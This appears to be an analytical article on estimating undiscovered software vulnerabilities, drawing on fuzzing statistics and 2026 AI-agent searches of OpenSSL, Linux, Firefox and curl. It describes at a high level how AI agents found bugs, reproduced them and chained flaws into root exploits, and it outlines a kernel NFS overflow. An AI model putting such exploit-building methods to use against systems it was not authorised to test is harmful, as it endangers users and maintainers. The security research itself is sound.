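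The record of Android's actual flaws is stronger evidence. Around 2019, its developers began to write more new code in languages that prevent most memory-safety bugs. They kept most of the old code, so the majority of Android was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Yet memory-safety bugs fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and Google (2025) put the share below 20 percent a year later. The number of these bugs also fell, to a projected 36 for all of 2024.

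If the old code had kept producing as many reports per line as new code, the total could hardly have dropped so far. Some of the decline may have come from other work that Google acknowledges doing to make the unsafe code safer, or from researchers spending more of their time on new features. Even so, the figures fit Google's view that most of the flaws people were finding had been in recent code. They would also be much the same if the old code contained many flaws that the search methods of those years almost never found.

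## What does the yield of fuzzing say about the flaws it has not found?

A drop in reports from human reviewers is hard to interpret because nobody records how hard they looked. A fuzzer's effort is much easier to measure because the software logs how many inputs it has tried and which code they reached, so researchers can compare the number of bugs found with the effort spent. Two large programmes have built up such records over most of a decade: OSS-Fuzz, for open-source projects in general, and syzbot, for the Linux kernel.

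### Many finds at first, then a trickle

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. Five months later, *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 264 potential vulnerabilities. The service was running 10 trillion inputs a day. By May 2025, the service reported over 50,000 bugs and 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects. A later announcement, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), gives only "tens of thousands of bugs".

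Syzbot repeatedly builds the latest kernel and tests it with syzkaller, a fuzzer that generates sequences of the requests that programs make to the kernel. According to *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, syzbot has reported more than 13,500 bugs since 2017. Most bugs that syzkaller finds never receive a CVE, either because developers fix them before the next release or because their effect on security is unclear.

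These totals keep growing as projects join and developers write new code, so they are weak evidence about the flaws that remain. The timing of the finds is more informative. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) followed 878 projects through about 1.12 million OSS-Fuzz sessions and calculated how often each successive session found a bug.

| Session after joining | Share of projects with a find |
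|---|---|
| 1st | 36% |
| 2nd | 20% |
| 26th | 4.9% |
| Later sessions (median) | 2.19% |

The early finds were mostly a backlog that had built up before anyone fuzzed the code. After that, the share of sessions that found a bug hardly fell. It is 2.19 percent for the average project, or about one session in 46. Nearly all the projects run one session a day, so this amounts to about eight such sessions a year, even for projects that joined years ago.

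Most of the eight bugs found each year may be new. Shirai and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which recent changes had introduced 77 percent of the bugs that fuzzing found. If the same share applies here, only about two of the eight would be older bugs, and the rest would reflect how fast developers add new ones.

Extra fuzzing of the same kind takes many sessions to find a vulnerability. *Raise or Check?* (2026) used records from 15 C and C++ projects to simulate several ways of adding sessions on days when the latest changes looked risky. The most efficient way needed about 92 extra sessions for each vulnerability.

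*[syzbot] Monthly bpf report (Feb 2026)* lists two new issues in bpf, the part of the kernel that runs small programs supplied by users. Another 25 were still open, and developers had fixed 318. Those 343 issues accumulated over eight or nine years, an average of three or four a month, so one month with two new issues is no sign of a slowdown.

A fuzzer may also stop finding new bugs because a known bug keeps crashing the test machine before the fuzzer can reach them. Tetsuo Handa, a kernel developer, warned in *Policy regarding linux-next only changes* (2026) that one minor bug can prevent syzbot from discovering critical bugs in other modules. He added that kernel developers were losing interest in fixing the bugs syzbot reports.

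### How much of the code the harnesses reach

The share of a project's code that fuzzers run, called its coverage, varies widely. Among projects in OSS-Fuzz, GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports coverage of 93 percent for the compression library bzip2, about 60 percent for the PDF library Poppler, and about 19 percent for GStreamer, which handles audio and video on many Linux desktops and had two active fuzzers. In December 2024, after GStreamer had been fuzzed continuously for seven years, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it. The fuzzers had not run about four-fifths of its code, so the years without reports were no evidence of whether that code had flaws.

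A project can have a respectable coverage percentage while important code goes untested. Ubuntu's document viewer uses Poppler to open PDFs, but it also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older format that few people still use. Poppler's OSS-Fuzz build did not include it. The same researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, and a colleague turned that flaw into an attack that took control of a computer when the user opened a malicious file. GitHub also says that some enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz isn't testing them, although their developers may believe it is.

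Fuzzing a project for longer doesn't reliably close these gaps. Shirai and colleagues found that median coverage across all projects rose steadily with the number of sessions, but within individual projects the typical correlation between sessions and coverage was almost zero (0.006). The overall rise may therefore partly reflect which projects had been enrolled long enough to be counted. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the fuzzers kept running nearly the same number of lines while developers added code, so the share covered fell steadily.

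Running a line of code is also a weak test for bugs in it. GitHub gives the example of a function that a fuzzer had called 1,910 times without supplying 4,312, the one value that makes it divide by zero.

### The chance of seeing something new

If a fuzzer has run for a week and found no crashes, a second week would probably find none either. To estimate how likely that is, Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, took a method from ecology, where researchers face a similar problem when they count species.

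An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest never catches every species. If many of the species in the traps have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. If every species has turned up dozens of times, the next insect will almost certainly belong to a familiar one. In Böhme's version, each input is an insect, and its species is the way the program behaves, such as the path the input takes through the code and whether it causes a crash. The estimate takes one division:

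```
chance that the next input shows something new
    = behaviours seen exactly once / inputs tried
```

Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimator. If all the inputs were shuffled, the last one would show new behaviour only if no other input had shown the same behaviour. The chance of that is the share of inputs whose behaviour appeared exactly once, and the next input should have about the same chance of showing something new.

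For example, suppose that a fuzzer has tried a billion inputs and seen 20 behaviours exactly once:

```
20 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 50,000,000
50,000,000 inputs / 1,000 a second = 50,000 seconds, about 14 hours
```

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that decodes images, and published the figures from the first day:

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Inputs needed for the next new path |
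|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 1.3 million |

AFL never crashed the library, but the figures still give an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a flaw. Any input that triggered an undiscovered flaw would also produce a new behaviour, so exposing a flaw can be no more likely than seeing a new behaviour, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also explains. After 24 hours, that limit was about one in 1.3 million.

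A limit on the chance that fuzzing will find a new flaw does not show how many flaws remain. As with finds per year, a few flaws that are fairly easy to find can produce the same figure as many that are harder to find. New paths that contain no flaws can also produce it.

Ecologists have a separate formula, called Chao1, for the number of species they haven't seen:

```
unseen behaviours = (seen once)² / (2 × seen twice)
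```

At 12 hours, AFL had reached 447 paths once and 70 paths twice, which gives an estimate of about 1,430 paths still to find. It found only about 450 more by the end of the week. At 24 hours, the counts were 95 and 42, which gives an estimate of about 107, but AFL found about 300 more in the next six days. In the 12 hours between the two estimates, the error went from about three times too high to about three times too low. Flaws are also much rarer than paths, so there is little reason to expect an estimate based on a handful of crashes to be more accurate.

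Coverage is hard to predict partly because AFL doesn't sample from a fixed population. When an input reaches new code, AFL tries variations on it, which can suddenly reach a whole new area of the program. Ten minutes into one test, AFL had covered 70.5 percent of the library's statements, and Böhme predicted 71.7 percent at 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3 percent. Later predictions were much closer, mostly within one percentage point.

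Shirai and colleagues describe work by Böhme and others showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer uses coverage feedback. They also cite a method that accounts for the fuzzer's changing behaviour and reduces errors in predicted coverage growth by up to a factor of ten.

*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) deals with side channels, which are leaks through things like how long a program takes to run. A differential fuzzer looks for the largest difference between two runs of a program that ought to look alike. The paper estimates how likely longer fuzzing is to find a difference larger than any found so far, much as engineers estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record.

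All these estimates concern only the inputs that a particular fuzzer would generate. In a footnote, Böhme limits his statistical claims to AFL's "search space". GitHub gives an example of a flaw outside that space, a 2022 vulnerability in the XML library libxml2 that needs an input of more than two gigabytes. AFL limits inputs to about one megabyte, so it has no chance of finding this flaw, and nobody could infer that the flaw exists from the number of paths seen once.

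Attackers also don't have to choose inputs at random. Random testing would almost never hit the values behind the 1998 OpenBSD crash, but someone who understood the code could send them on the first attempt. A low chance that any one random input triggers a flaw is therefore reassuring about accidents and about attackers who run the same fuzzer, but much less so about attackers who read the code.

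### The cost of each additional flaw

If the remaining flaws are merely rare, more computers might seem to be the answer. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, studied how far extra machines help. They collected more than four years' worth of processor time from nearly 300 programs:

- 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, which libFuzzer tested for six hours each, four times over
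- 25 benchmark programs with at least one known vulnerability each, which libFuzzer tested for six hours, 20 times over
- six other programs, including FFmpeg and Wireshark, which AFL tested for at least four days, ten times over

The study found that adding machines greatly shortens the time needed to find the same flaws. LibFuzzer stops when a program first crashes, and on a single machine, 166 of the runs on the OSS-Fuzz programs had stopped after 5 hours and 55 minutes. With 512 machines, the same number would stop in less than a minute.

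Each time the number of machines doubled, the number of flaws found in a given time rose by roughly the same small amount. A steady gain in flaws found therefore requires exponentially more machines.

Both results follow if flaws differ widely in how hard they are to hit. Suppose a program has five flaws, each ten times as hard to hit as the one before, and each machine tries 1,000 inputs a second. The average times would be:

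| Chance per input | One machine | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 1 in 10 million | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 in 100 million | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 1 billion | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1 in 10 billion | 116 days | 28 hours |

Using 100 machines instead of one would find each flaw 100 times sooner. But in 28 hours, one machine would typically find about three of the flaws, and 100 machines would find only about five.

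Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequences with a thought experiment. Google's fuzzing on 25,000 machines stops finding bugs, so Google switches to 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most about five more. This favors defenders who search first, provided that attackers use the same tools.

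Böhme and Falk simulated 512 machines by dividing their recorded times by 512, which assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly. Real machines would take longer. They also removed the sample inputs that the OSS-Fuzz projects supply, because with those inputs the fuzzer often stopped discovering anything new soon after it started. The results therefore describe a fuzzer that starts from nothing, but those early stops suggest that in many projects libFuzzer had already found most of what it could with the existing harnesses.

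Progress could also be worse than the general pattern, or resume unexpectedly. In Wireshark, 64 machines would have covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight would. In libxml2, coverage rose suddenly after a slow period. When that test was extended to three months, coverage grew steadily in two separate phases, so even a long plateau doesn't prove that a fuzzer will find no more code to cover.

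### New finds in code that others had fuzzed

Böhme's estimates and the cost of extra machines both describe one fuzzer with one set of harnesses, but which flaws are easy or hard to find depends on the tool. *FunFuzz* (2026) compares three fuzzers on GCC, a widely used compiler, over 24 hours. Fuzz4All stopped finding new failures fairly early and Kitten slowed down later in the run, while FunFuzz, which uses a language model to write test programs, kept finding more. Many of the failures it found never appeared in the other two runs. Someone who had run only Fuzz4All might have thought that GCC had few bugs left.

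The Linux kernel allows a longer test. Alexopoulos and colleagues reasoned that modern fuzzing, which became common around 2016, should have changed the average age at which kernel flaws were found. Fuzzers would first find many old bugs, raising the average. Continuous fuzzing would then catch new bugs quickly, and the average would fall well below its old level. The effect should be clearest for memory errors, which fuzzers are best at finding.

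Neither the rise nor the fall appeared. Up to 2020, the ages of memory flaws changed in much the same way as those of other flaws. Among the flaws whose origins other researchers had traced by hand, four of the five oldest were memory errors in the kernel, each about 5,000 days old. Syzkaller had found two of these four in the kernel's USB drivers.

Those drivers had already been through a good deal of fuzzing. Andrey Konovalov reported a batch of USB vulnerabilities in 2017, then resumed the work and reported another in 2019. USBFuzz, a separate tool that imitates USB devices, later found more in kernel versions that USBFuzz's creators described as extensively fuzzed. Alexopoulos and colleagues concluded that "already fuzzed" can be misleading even for a fairly small part of a complex system.

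The USB finds are stronger evidence than the lack of a fall in bug ages. The study counted only CVEs, and by then developers had fixed more than 3,000 kernel bugs found by syzkaller, most of which had no CVE. Fuzzing could have been working well without changing the average ages if it was catching many young bugs before they could become CVEs. In a 2024 discussion of the study on a Chromium mailing list, one participant suggested repeating it with all of Chrome's security bugs, for much the same reason.

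Later kernel work followed the same pattern as the USB drivers. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) describes SyzParam, a variant of syzkaller that also changes the settings of device drivers. It covered about a third more code than syzkaller across eight drivers and found 30 bugs, nine of which received CVEs. In 2025 syzbot became able to fuzz kernel code written in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, and Nogikh and colleagues reported eight findings in the first components it fuzzed.

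Sometimes the new element is just a more thorough effort. Böck had observed that the image tool ImageMagick, once easy to break, no longer had any trivial bugs for a fuzzer to find. In *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*, Gaynor describes adding ImageMagick to OSS-Fuzz in December 2017 and its offshoot GraphicsMagick two months later. OSS-Fuzz found security issues in each within hours, and eventually found more than 425 in total.

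### Harnesses written by AI

In 2023 Google began using language models to write harnesses. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes the process. The model receives a function's source code and examples of code that calls it, then writes a harness. If the harness doesn't compile, the model gets the error messages and tries again. Once the harness compiles, the model runs it briefly, corrects obvious mistakes, and helps judge whether a crash comes from the project or the harness.

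By November 2024 the new harnesses had added more than 370,000 lines of coverage across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434. The harnesses exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. The fuzzing was otherwise conventional, so these flaws had survived because no earlier harness had given the fuzzer a practical way to trigger them.

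One of the 26, CVE-2024-9143, was in OpenSSL. Google thinks the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written harness could have found it. It was found ten years after Heartbleed made OpenSSL one of the most closely examined libraries in the world. GitHub later counted 139 fuzzers for OpenSSL. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* cites the library as proof that fuzzing never finishes and that the supply of flaws is nowhere near exhausted. AISLE has an interest in that conclusion because it sells vulnerability discovery. The OpenSSL case supports the first claim much better than the second, since a single old flaw doesn't show how many others there are.

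The 26 finds amount to about one for every 14,000 newly covered lines. Multiplying that rate by the number of lines that OSS-Fuzz still doesn't reach wouldn't reliably estimate the remaining flaws, because not every find was in newly covered code. In cJSON, a small library for reading a common data format, people had already written a harness for the function that contained the flaw, but the AI-written harness called the function differently. Covered code can therefore still have flaws that a fuzzer could find, and the rate leaves out any that would need yet another harness. Google also said that its results probably contained more vulnerabilities than the 26 it had reported.

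## What have AI systems found in code that had already been searched?

Google used language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, but an ordinary fuzzer still searched for the bugs. Since 2025, several companies have used AI agents, models that can run tools such as compilers and debuggers on their own, to do the searching. The agents have searched projects that people had reviewed and fuzzed for years, including OpenSSL, Linux, OpenBSD, Firefox and curl.

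### How an agent searches

Carlini and colleagues describe how they used Claude Mythos Preview to find the 1998 OpenBSD flaw. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container without internet access and gave the model a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model then tested its guesses on the running program, adding debugging code where that helped. Each run ended with either a statement that it had found no bug or a report with steps to reproduce the bug and an exploit to demonstrate it.

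The researchers pointed each agent at a different file, because a thousand runs with the same prompt would tend to find the same few bugs. They started with the files that the model had rated most promising. They then gave each report to a fresh agent and asked whether the bug was "real and interesting", mainly to filter out real bugs that would affect almost nobody. Human specialists then checked the most severe bugs before anyone contacted the maintainers.

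Nicholas Carlini's search of Linux was simpler. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, he used a short script that ran through every source file in the kernel. For each file, the script told Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, that it was playing in a hacking competition and should look there for a vulnerability.

Mozilla connected its AI agents to the systems it already used to fuzz Firefox and track its bugs. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla's engineers had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code without running it, but got too many false alarms for this to be practical. The newer system writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug, so it can drop any it can't reproduce.

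### What the headline numbers count

A candidate is a flaw that a model has reported but nobody has checked. It becomes a confirmed flaw when maintainers or other specialists agree that it is real and affects security. A confirmed flaw may or may not get its own CVE, and the developers still have to fix it.

Not every real bug is a vulnerability. Anthropic found 112 real bugs in Firefox using Opus 4.6, but these led to fixes for only 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla announcement quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Later releases may have fixed a few more security-sensitive bugs from this group.

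The best-known results of 2026 count different things:

| Search | Announced | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, by AISLE | January | 12 | CVEs |
| Linux, with Opus 4.6 | Spring | 5 | Flaws fixed or reported to maintainers |
| OpenBSD, with Mythos Preview | April | Several dozen | Findings of unstated status |
| Many projects, with Mythos Preview | April | Thousands | Candidates, most of them unchecked by a person |
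| Firefox 150, with Mythos Preview | April | 271 | Fixed flaws |
| curl, by Anthropic's OSS Scanner | November | 45 | Candidates |

### Twelve flaws in OpenSSL

AISLE, the security company that also found curl's oldest known flaw, began analysing OpenSSL with its AI system in August 2025. On January 27, 2026, OpenSSL fixed twelve vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that some dated back to 1998 and that the twelve were spread across more than eight parts of the library.

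AISLE sells this kind of search and chooses which results to announce, so it can leave out projects where it found little and false alarms that its staff rejected. But OpenSSL's maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability in their library, and they also publish flaws found by others. AISLE had already found three of the four flaws in OpenSSL's September 2025 release. It found five of the seven in April 2026, according to Fort in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*. That makes 20 of 23 across three releases, a share AISLE couldn't have produced just by omitting its failures.

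OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one of the twelve flaws jointly to two AISLE researchers and someone at another company, Metadust. That flaw affected only versions 3.4 to 3.6, so the mistake was in fairly new code.

Most of the twelve were also minor; HackingPassion counts ten rated low, one moderate and one high. The result still matters because people had been examining OpenSSL closely ever since Heartbleed without reporting even the high-severity flaw.

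### Hidden, or just unattended?

The 23-year-old Linux flaw is in the kernel's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. An attacker needs two client machines. The first locks a file and identifies itself with an owner name of 1,024 bytes, which is unusually long but legal. The second asks for the same lock. The server sends a refusal that includes the first client's owner name, which makes the message 1,056 bytes long. The server saves this message in a 112-byte space, and the excess overwrites kernel memory with bytes the attacker chose.

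A fuzzer would have had to invent both clients and the long name, and send everything in the right order. But a reader commenting on *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* objected that the flaw was less well hidden than the title suggests. The developer's note from 2003 nearly predicted it, since it gave the size of the space and mentioned that locking would come "soon". The reader suggested that a title with "NFS" in it would have been fairer, apparently because few people examine that code. (The note is dated September 2003, so the age is closer to 22 and a half years, and the code can't have been vulnerable until developers added locking.)

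The same reader agreed that almost nobody would find the flaw with a fuzzer, and thought Claude had helped most by explaining a decades-old protocol. The objection is probably right about why the flaw lasted so long, but it is less reassuring about the flaws that remain. Carlini's script opened every file in the kernel, including those that no human researcher found interesting, and an attacker could do the same.

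The article lists five Linux vulnerabilities that Carlini had fixed or reported. He said he had several hundred more crashes that he hadn't had time to check, and he wouldn't send the maintainers "potential slop". He also tried two models released a few months before Opus 4.6, and they found only a small fraction of what it had found, so the difference came from rapid improvement in the models rather than from the script.

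### Mythos Preview's thousands of candidates

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The roughly one thousand runs on OpenBSD had cost less than $20,000. Carlini and colleagues say the run that found the 1998 flaw cost less than $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The other runs produced several dozen findings, none as serious. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000, and by the time of the announcement FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the vulnerabilities those runs found.

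The researchers also compared models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, running each model once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each produced 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest level and about 100 at the second. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at those two levels combined. These counts are of crashes, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

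Carlini and colleagues also reported thousands more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in open-source and commercial software. They hired security contractors to check 198 of the reports by hand. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's in 89 percent of cases and were within one level in 98 percent.

That agreement is strong, but it measures how well the model judged severity in reports that had already passed its own checks, not how often its reports were confirmed. The researchers also sent the most severe reports to people first, so the 198 probably weren't a random sample. They wrote only that if the agreement held for the rest, they would have more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

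Maintainers had completely patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws by then, so outsiders could examine very little of the evidence. The researchers published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of the secret reports and promised to replace them with the reports later. Anyone will then be able to use the hashes to confirm that Anthropic had the reports in April, but not to tell whether the maintainers will agree with them.

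### The 271 fixes in Firefox 150

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. These fixes are better evidence than the thousands of candidates, because Mozilla's engineers judged each bug and changed the code. They rated 180 of the bugs high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means normal user behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, but Mozilla doesn't usually test whether an attacker could exploit it.

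A count of CVEs would miss nearly all of these bugs, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself and gives each group one CVE. Firefox 150 had three such groups, covering 316 bugs in total. These were the 271 and others found by fuzzing, by hand or with different models. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all of April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders had reported only 41 of the 423.

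Some of the flaws were old, including one of 15 years and one of 20, and neglect doesn't explain all of them. One was in the compiler that speeds up code on web pages, which researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. Fuzzers had missed another for years. It required a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number much as the slice counter did in FFmpeg. "An elite human researcher" could have found every flaw, according to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, but no team of such researchers could have found them as fast.

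One objection from readers of LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a news item about the announcement, concerned how many false reports Mozilla had sorted through, since 271 real bugs would be much less impressive among 27,100 claims. Mozilla's later account partly addresses this, because Mozilla's system has to demonstrate each bug with a test case, but the account doesn't give the number of reports the engineers rejected.

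The second objection was that Mozilla had no proper baseline. Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes and Mythos Preview to 271, but Mozilla hadn't run the two models under the same conditions. Mozilla credits its progress to both better models and better techniques for directing them, so the gap between 22 and 271 overstates what the new model contributed. The OSS-Fuzz comparison is fairer, and the gap there was about twofold.

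Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates the code that handles web pages, by altering the basic templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla had responded by locking those templates by default. Its engineers saw in the logs that the AI agents had tried this route many times and never got through. Their failure is fairly good evidence that no flaws of this particular kind remain, because the engineers could see what the agents had tried and why it hadn't worked.

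### What curl's maintainers made of the reports

For much of 2025, AI mostly wasted open-source maintainers' time. In *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer describes junk reports so frequent that the project ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026. After curl returned to the reporting service HackerOne in March, the junk largely stopped. The number of reports doubled again, but the share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16 percent. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, noticed the same change. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said, as quoted by a reader in a discussion of *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*.

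AI searches of curl by AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months when Mythos Preview first searched the code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the resulting report of May 6, which covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one, with low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

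Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been "primarily marketing". In the same post, he wrote that AI tools were significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and that projects that hadn't used them would probably find a huge number of flaws. These views are consistent because earlier tools had already found the easier bugs in curl before Mythos Preview searched it. He added that AI tools had found only new examples of familiar kinds of error.

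A second result from curl shows that one system can stop finding bugs while another still finds many, as happened with the fuzzers tested on GCC. On August 24, Stenberg posted that Mythos and Codex Security could find nothing more. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs within days, all of low severity. AISLE advertised this as a six-to-zero victory in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE chose the comparison, but Stenberg had already published the baseline. The score doesn't rank the tools, because Mythos and Codex Security had found bugs in curl earlier.

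The most recent large batch came from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service modelled on OSS-Fuzz. Curl joined in late October, and on November 5 its maintainers received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) says the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

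| Search of curl | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| AISLE, August | 29 | 6 within days | At least 21% |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5 | 11% |

The 11 percent understates how accurate OSS Scanner was, because 41 of its 45 reports, or 91 percent, described a real problem. Curl had also just raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so more of the reports might have counted as vulnerabilities a few months earlier. Stenberg judged the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. He noted that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into, and said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial.

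Other reports have been more serious. Curl's October 14 release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, including one rated high severity, which Stenberg said was only the third such flaw since 2021. AI probably played a part in finding it, because Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the project had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months and that all of them involved AI to some extent. AISLE had 35 published curl CVEs by then, more than any other group or person, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026).

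By late 2026, Stenberg was complaining that the reports were far too long and too numerous, no longer that they were worthless. "Slop" had practically disappeared since the spring, and most reports now came with a working demonstration of the problem. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, wrote that curl received about ten reports a day in one week in October, and that he spent most of that week sorting through them. The rate had been just over one a day in May, when he was already describing unprecedented pressure on the team in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

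In response, the curl project has since October 26 required people to file reports of low or medium severity in public, where volunteers can help assess and fix the flaws. More than 90 percent of curl's reports in recent years fell below high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Attackers can read these reports before a fix is ready, but the maintainers decided they could no longer handle them all in private.

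## How many of the flaws found could an attacker use?

Curl's maintainers rated most of the flaws that AI tools found in their code as minor. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that each let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The results differ partly because the software differs and partly because OpenAI assigned its agents to turn the most promising bugs into working attacks.

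### From a bug to a usable attack

An attacker first needs a way to send input to the faulty code. PHP's maintainers dismissed one overflow because only someone who already controlled the server's configuration could trigger it. The attacker also needs some control over what goes wrong. The 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, probably too few to build an attack on.

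The system's protections can also keep an attacker from using a flaw. A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places just after a block of memory. An overflow that runs past the block changes the value. The program checks the value before going on and stops if it is wrong. Address randomisation puts code and data in different places each time the system starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know where they are. Browsers also run the code that handles web pages in a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over that code still doesn't control the computer.

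The result also has to be worth having. Four outcomes matter most here:

| Outcome | What the attacker gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The program or machine stops | OpenBSD's 1998 flaw |
| Information leak | Private memory, such as keys or the location of the kernel's data | Heartbleed |
| Local privilege escalation | Full control, starting from a limited account | Baron Samedit |
| Remote code execution | The ability to run code over a network | Log4Shell |

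A minor flaw can become serious in combination with another. If a leak reveals where the kernel keeps its data, an attacker can aim a memory error that was useless by itself. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to gain root. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this skill at assembling complete attacks concerned them most when they tested the model.

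Initial reports can also understate a flaw's severity. In November 2024 syzkaller reported a kernel flaw as an invalid read, because the sanitizer flagged only the first bad access. The code then wrote to the same location, and Mythos Preview later used that write to gain root. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more severe than previously thought.

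### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how the company used GPT-6 Cyber in mid-October 2026 to find flaws in the Linux kernel, exploit them and write patches. *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the target was the latest kernel on an unmodified desktop system from a commonly used distribution, with its standard protections switched on.

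The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. One group of agents picked out the roughly 2.8 million lines (about 7 percent) that matter for security and that a user with few privileges can reach. A second group searched that code and produced 2,308 candidate flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each candidate in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 of them.

Another set of agents tried to exploit the most promising bugs. They demonstrated 291 information leaks and wrote 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access. Some of those exploits relied on the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities.

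| Stage | Number | Share of candidates | Share of reproduced bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | 100% | |
| Reproduced | 1,724 | 74.7% | 100% |
| Information leaks | 291 | 12.6% | 16.9% |
| Local privilege escalations | 948 | 41.1% | 55.0% |

The 55 percent may be too low, because the 1,724 reproduced bugs could include duplicates that OpenAI removed only at the end. If each of the 1,169 exploits began with a different reproduced bug, 68 percent of those bugs led to root access. The agents also concentrated on the most promising bugs, so the rest aren't necessarily harmless.

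The run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. That includes failed attempts but not the salaries of the people who built the system and check its results. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the whole run took 30 hours, but Markovic gives that as the time taken to reproduce the bugs, so writing the exploits may have taken longer.

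People still had to check the agents' results. In an earlier run, the agents reported 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained root through an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one. Those 20 exploits worked, but counting them as reported would have credited the wrong bugs. OpenAI then tightened its rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

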